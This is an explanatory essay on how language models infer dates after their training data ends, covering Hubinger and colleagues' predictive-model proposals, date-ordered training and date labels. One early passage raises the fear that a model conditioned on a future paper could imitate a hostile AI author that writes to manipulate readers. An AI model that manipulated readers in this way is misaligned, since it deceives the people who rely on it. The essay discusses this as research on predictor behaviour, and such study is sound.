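Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such a paper already existing, and 1 in 2 to one existing by 2050. Leaving fiction aside, it should place the paper in the real future if it assigns a probability above 1 in 5,000 to its data including texts from 2050. At exactly 1 in 5,000, the two explanations are equally likely (1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000). If the probability is lower, the model should place the paper in an altered present.

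If the conditional describes the real future, the model has to fill in more than two decades of research that led up to the paper. If it describes an altered present, the model has to explain how somebody solved the problem without any of the model's other documents mentioning it. Every explanation is strange, and a good predictor picks the least strange one. Hubinger's team fear that the model could infer that a hostile AI wrote the paper to manipulate its readers. They also allow for a milder outcome, in which the model infers a world where alignment research is further along. A developer could make the conditional less strange by removing whatever contradicts it from the training data, provided the model doesn't also learn to predict the removal.

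Predicting the real future also carries risks, because the assumed date affects who the author is likely to be. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a predictor that places a brilliant paper in 2050 may imitate an AI author whose goals are unknown. Hubinger's team are agnostic about whether predicting the present or the future is better.

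Their reasoning about hostile authors is speculative, and it depends on how the model weighs several tiny probabilities against each other. The narrower point about dates relies on far fewer assumptions. If a model can't place a text after the end of its training data, it will answer any request for later work with present-day work, fiction, or something odd.

### What the models of the time did

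Hubinger and colleagues found anecdotal evidence of how real models treat later dates. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to write like someone living at the time of its training, even when the prompt explicitly asked for an authentic text from the future. It used "today" to mean the time of its training, not the date in the prompt.

They also showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year.

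The pattern was erratic, though. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted an article on the Democrats' midterm success dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and an article on snowy weather in New York dated to July. A predictor that compared each date with the end of its data would have been no more likely to accept 2100 than 2050. The results fit a looser tendency to treat unfamiliar years as suspicious. The model had also been through post-training, so its answers to a direct question may not show how a pure predictor would continue such an article.

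The team weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated texts about the future as fiction, and asked for more study. They also withdrew an example. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 had replied that there is no single solution. In an earlier draft of their paper, adding a future date to the heading produced a better attempt, but further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real". The published version instead attributes the document to ARC, an alignment research group, which led the model to announce a full solution and describe it in generalities.

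Gemini 3's disbelief about the date in 2025 looks like a stronger version of what text-davinci-002 did, but Gemini 3 is a chatbot, and its disbelief seems to be due in large part to its post-training.

### Training in date order

Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that developers could train a model to generalize to later dates, and they propose two ways. One is to present the training text in date order. The model would then always be predicting what comes next after seeing only the past, as the vault program does. A question about next month would resemble its training task.

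They see a weakness in this. If the text runs without gaps, the model only practices predicting a very short way ahead, and if there are large gaps, it gets few examples. Someone could run a model that predicts a minute ahead over and over to look further, but such a model seems less likely to make good long-range predictions directly.

Researchers have since trained models in date order, mainly to keep the models' knowledge up to date. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens of web crawls from 2018 to 2025, one year after another. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They tested both models on about 7,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball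 team in a given year.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024, although its data covered that year. The date-ordered model did best on 2024, the last full year before its data ended, answering 38.6 percent of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 32.4 percent for 2020. The two models did equally well on tests of general ability. Larger open models trained in the usual way scored higher overall but showed the same decline toward the present.

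Date order therefore corrects some of the bias toward older facts, and it might also give a model a later and more accurate estimate of when its data ends. Fabre and colleagues did not test that, or how their models treat text dated after the data. Each yearly version did score lower on the years after its data ended, but that would have happened anyway, because a model can't know about a coach hired after its data ends.

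Their setup also differs from the one Hubinger's team had in mind. Web crawls contain a lot of old text, so when the model moved from the 2022 crawls to the 2023 crawls, only part of the text it had to predict came from its future.

Training in date order also made the model forget older facts. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions worsened the scores for nearly every year. Mixing crawls from 2020 into the last stage of training helped a little with older facts but made the model worse on facts from after 2020.

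A model that learned its facts in date order might be able to tell recent ones from old ones by how recently it learned them. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models carry a linear trace of when they learned each thing, and that the trace survives long further training on shuffled data. Whether this also happens in pretraining is an open question.

Prediction gets harder with distance in time, even for a model that knows the current date. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models predict text steadily worse the further it is in time from their training text, and their performance drops more for later text than for earlier text.

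Researchers can already test whether a language model treats text dated after its training data as fiction. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly versions of models with up to 4 billion weights, covering 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text that was available by its date. A researcher could show the June 2018 version real articles from 2020, once with their true dates and once dated 2017. If the model takes later dates as a sign of fiction, it should predict the articles less accurately with their true dates than with the 2017 date.

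### Labeling text with its date

Hubinger and colleagues also propose labeling all training text with its true date and web address. Someone who wants a text from 2030 can then put 2030 in the label. A date in the body is weaker evidence of when the text was written, since a novelist could have put it there.

They suggest inserting the labels at random points, with the date and the address in random order. A user could then open a label after any passage and see which dates the model assigns high probability, which would measure the hidden variable directly.

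Labels work by making false dates rarer. Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that careful labeling cuts the share of texts falsely dated March 2027 from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million. If a model thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that its data reaches that month, it should now put the chance that a text with that label is genuine at 91 percent, up from 9 percent.

This depends on the labels being right, and on the model having learned that they are. Hubinger's team advise developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make that commitment as obvious to the model as they can. They think putting a false label on a prompt after training should do no harm, as long as the model has learned only to predict its training data. In practice some labels will be wrong. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models trained strictly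 on text from before a given date, but even it warns that errors in recorded publication dates can let later text in.

The best test of date labels came before the proposal. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model from Google's T5 family to fill in missing names and dates in news articles from 2010 to 2018. Every example began with its year, as in "year: 2014". One comparison model was trained on the same articles without the year, and another setup used nine models, one for each year. The table gives the perplexity of each setup (lower is better).

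| | Articles from 2010–2018 | Articles from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Year at the start | 11.33 | 13.58 |
| A separate model for each year | 13.62 | 23.30 |

The label improved perplexity by 3 percent on the years in the training data and by 5.5 percent on the two later years. The model seems to have treated 2019 as the year after 2018. If it had treated an unfamiliar year as a sign of fiction, the label should have worsened perplexity on the later years.

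However, it couldn't describe what had happened in 2019. None of the models got a fact right if it had changed after the training period, and the label only helped with facts that had stayed the same. The model also had some exposure to the later years, because the T5 model it was built from had already been trained on web text collected in April 2019.

Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether the model became less sure of its answers as the date label moved further into the future. Its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before, as it should. They then wrote 86 questions about the future, covering things that move every year, like the NBA All-Star Game, and things that never move, like the Space Needle in Seattle. The model's uncertainty about the fixed things stayed roughly flat up to 2022 and then grew, although landmarks are no more likely to move in 2025 than in 2021.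 On this small test, the model's uncertainty began to go wrong once the label was about four years past its training data.

Work on labels since then has mostly used web addresses or places, and it has turned up two costs that would probably apply to dates as well:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained only on labeled text do worse when the label is missing, so its recipe leaves the label out for the last tenth of training. It also trains the model to read labels but not to predict them, because predicting them slightly hurt performance on later tasks. A user could give such a model a date but couldn't ask it for one, which defeats the purpose of random labels.
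- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that labels make a model worse at inferring hidden properties from a short prompt without one. With longer prompts the difference disappeared. If dates behave the same way, a model raised on date labels would be a poorer judge of when somebody wrote a short unlabeled message, and most messages to chatbots are like that.

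*MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from labels that show where news text comes from, and suggested publication dates as a possible next step.

Anyone who wants to combine the two remedies should look at Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They invented 25,000 people and wrote records of their studies and jobs for every year from 2000 to 2024. They then trained small models on the records in date order or shuffled, with and without the words "In 2010," (or whichever year) at the start. To see how much the year could help, they calculated

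value of the year = lowest possible loss without it − lowest possible loss with it

When the data was in date order, the value was close to zero. People seldom change jobs, so nearby records nearly always agree, and a model can predict well without using the year. In shuffled data, a person's old and new employers can appear next to each other, and the model needs the year to predict the right one.

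The model trained on labeled records in date order did well on the period it had just seen and badly on questions about other years, while the shuffled model did well on all of them. So a model trained in date order doesn't need to learn what the labels mean. Zhao and Zhu also tried shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones, which preserved both kinds of knowledge. All their questions concern years within the data, so their results don't show whether this compromise helps with later dates.

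### Is there one estimate?

The year a model names as the end of its data and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training and can be far apart. Measurements don't support the predictor view's assumption that a model has a single estimate of when its data ends and uses it for everything.

That disagreement is less damaging than it looks for base models, which are only continuing documents of many dates when they name a year.

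When van Adrichem and colleagues gave a fine-tuned OLMo2-1B the system prompt "The current year is 1988", the model named 1988 when asked for the year, but its verbs switched from past to future only at 2022. The training data extends well past 1988, so its end has no bearing on this case. A real document from 1988 would use the future tense about 2005, and so would a novel set in 1988. The past tense would make sense if the model took the date for a misprint, but then it probably wouldn't have repeated the date when asked for the year. This model doesn't treat the stated date as an observation from which to infer other things, such as which years are still to come.

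It is also a tiny model, and a defender of the predictor view can reply that larger models should be more coherent, since consistent dating helps prediction and better predictors should therefore date more consistently. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly that the sophistication of their picture depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Some evidence supports the reply. At the end of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave ten answers about the current year with a standard deviation of 3.8 years, compared with 15 for the 1-billion-parameter version. In experiments by Dhingra and colleagues, adding a year label did not improve the smallest model's accuracy on facts that change over time (20.7 without it, 20.5 with it), but it raised the largest model's from 28.4 to 30.5.

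The same data also contains counterexamples. The larger OLMo 2 gave consistent answers about the date, but they were wrong, averaging 2016, eight years before the year its verbs implied. After the first stage of pretraining, the smaller model was more consistent. In the prompting experiments by van Adrichem's team, the largest Qwen3.5 model's verbs followed the stated year most often, but smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

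Explicit reasoning seems to help more than size. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put events they already knew into date order. Most models kept neighboring events in the right order but had trouble with the overall order as the lists grew longer. GPT-5 ordered every list perfectly at medium or high reasoning effort, but at low effort it made mistakes on longer lists, as earlier models had.

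A model that works out a timeline when asked may still not use it when picking the next word of a story or report. The predictor view concerns the second situation, where nothing prompts the model to think about the date. The lists also contained only past events, so a perfect score doesn't show that GPT-5 has a settled view of the present.

The probability calculation above still holds, because it applies to whatever estimate the model uses. But an incoherent model may use several estimates. It could begin a page dated March 2027 as a genuine report and, a few paragraphs later, use "today" to refer to 2025. GPT-3.5's texts with future dates had this flaw.

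### The camera and the conversation

Even a perfectly coherent predictor would lack information a chatbot needs about the present, because every conversation takes place after data collection stops.

Hubinger and colleagues hope for a model with a fixed, physical idea of its "camera", the means by which it observes the world. This camera would cover only the training data, so the model would treat a user's message as a hypothetical document that might have appeared in that data. A chatbot, however, should assume that the message is real and that somebody has just sent it.

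Suppose a chatbot is in service from September 2026 to August 2027, people use it equally often throughout, and every conversation opens with a date. One conversation in 12 really takes place in March 2027. Even if 1 in 1,000 conversations falsely carried that date, a date of March 2027 would be correct 99 percent of the time. The predictor, by contrast, gave the same date a probability of 67 percent or 9 percent.

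Both figures can be right because one applies to a document in the training data and the other to a conversation. A chatbot that treats today's date as fictional is judging its own conversation as if it were a training document.

A chatbot still has to estimate when the documents people give it were written, such as a chapter of a novel dated March 2027 or the press release about the museum that will reopen "next year". It does this as a predictor does, except that the latest possible date is now the day of the conversation rather than the end of its training data. If the prompt gives the date as February 2027, the press release could have been written that year, so the museum could reopen in 2028.
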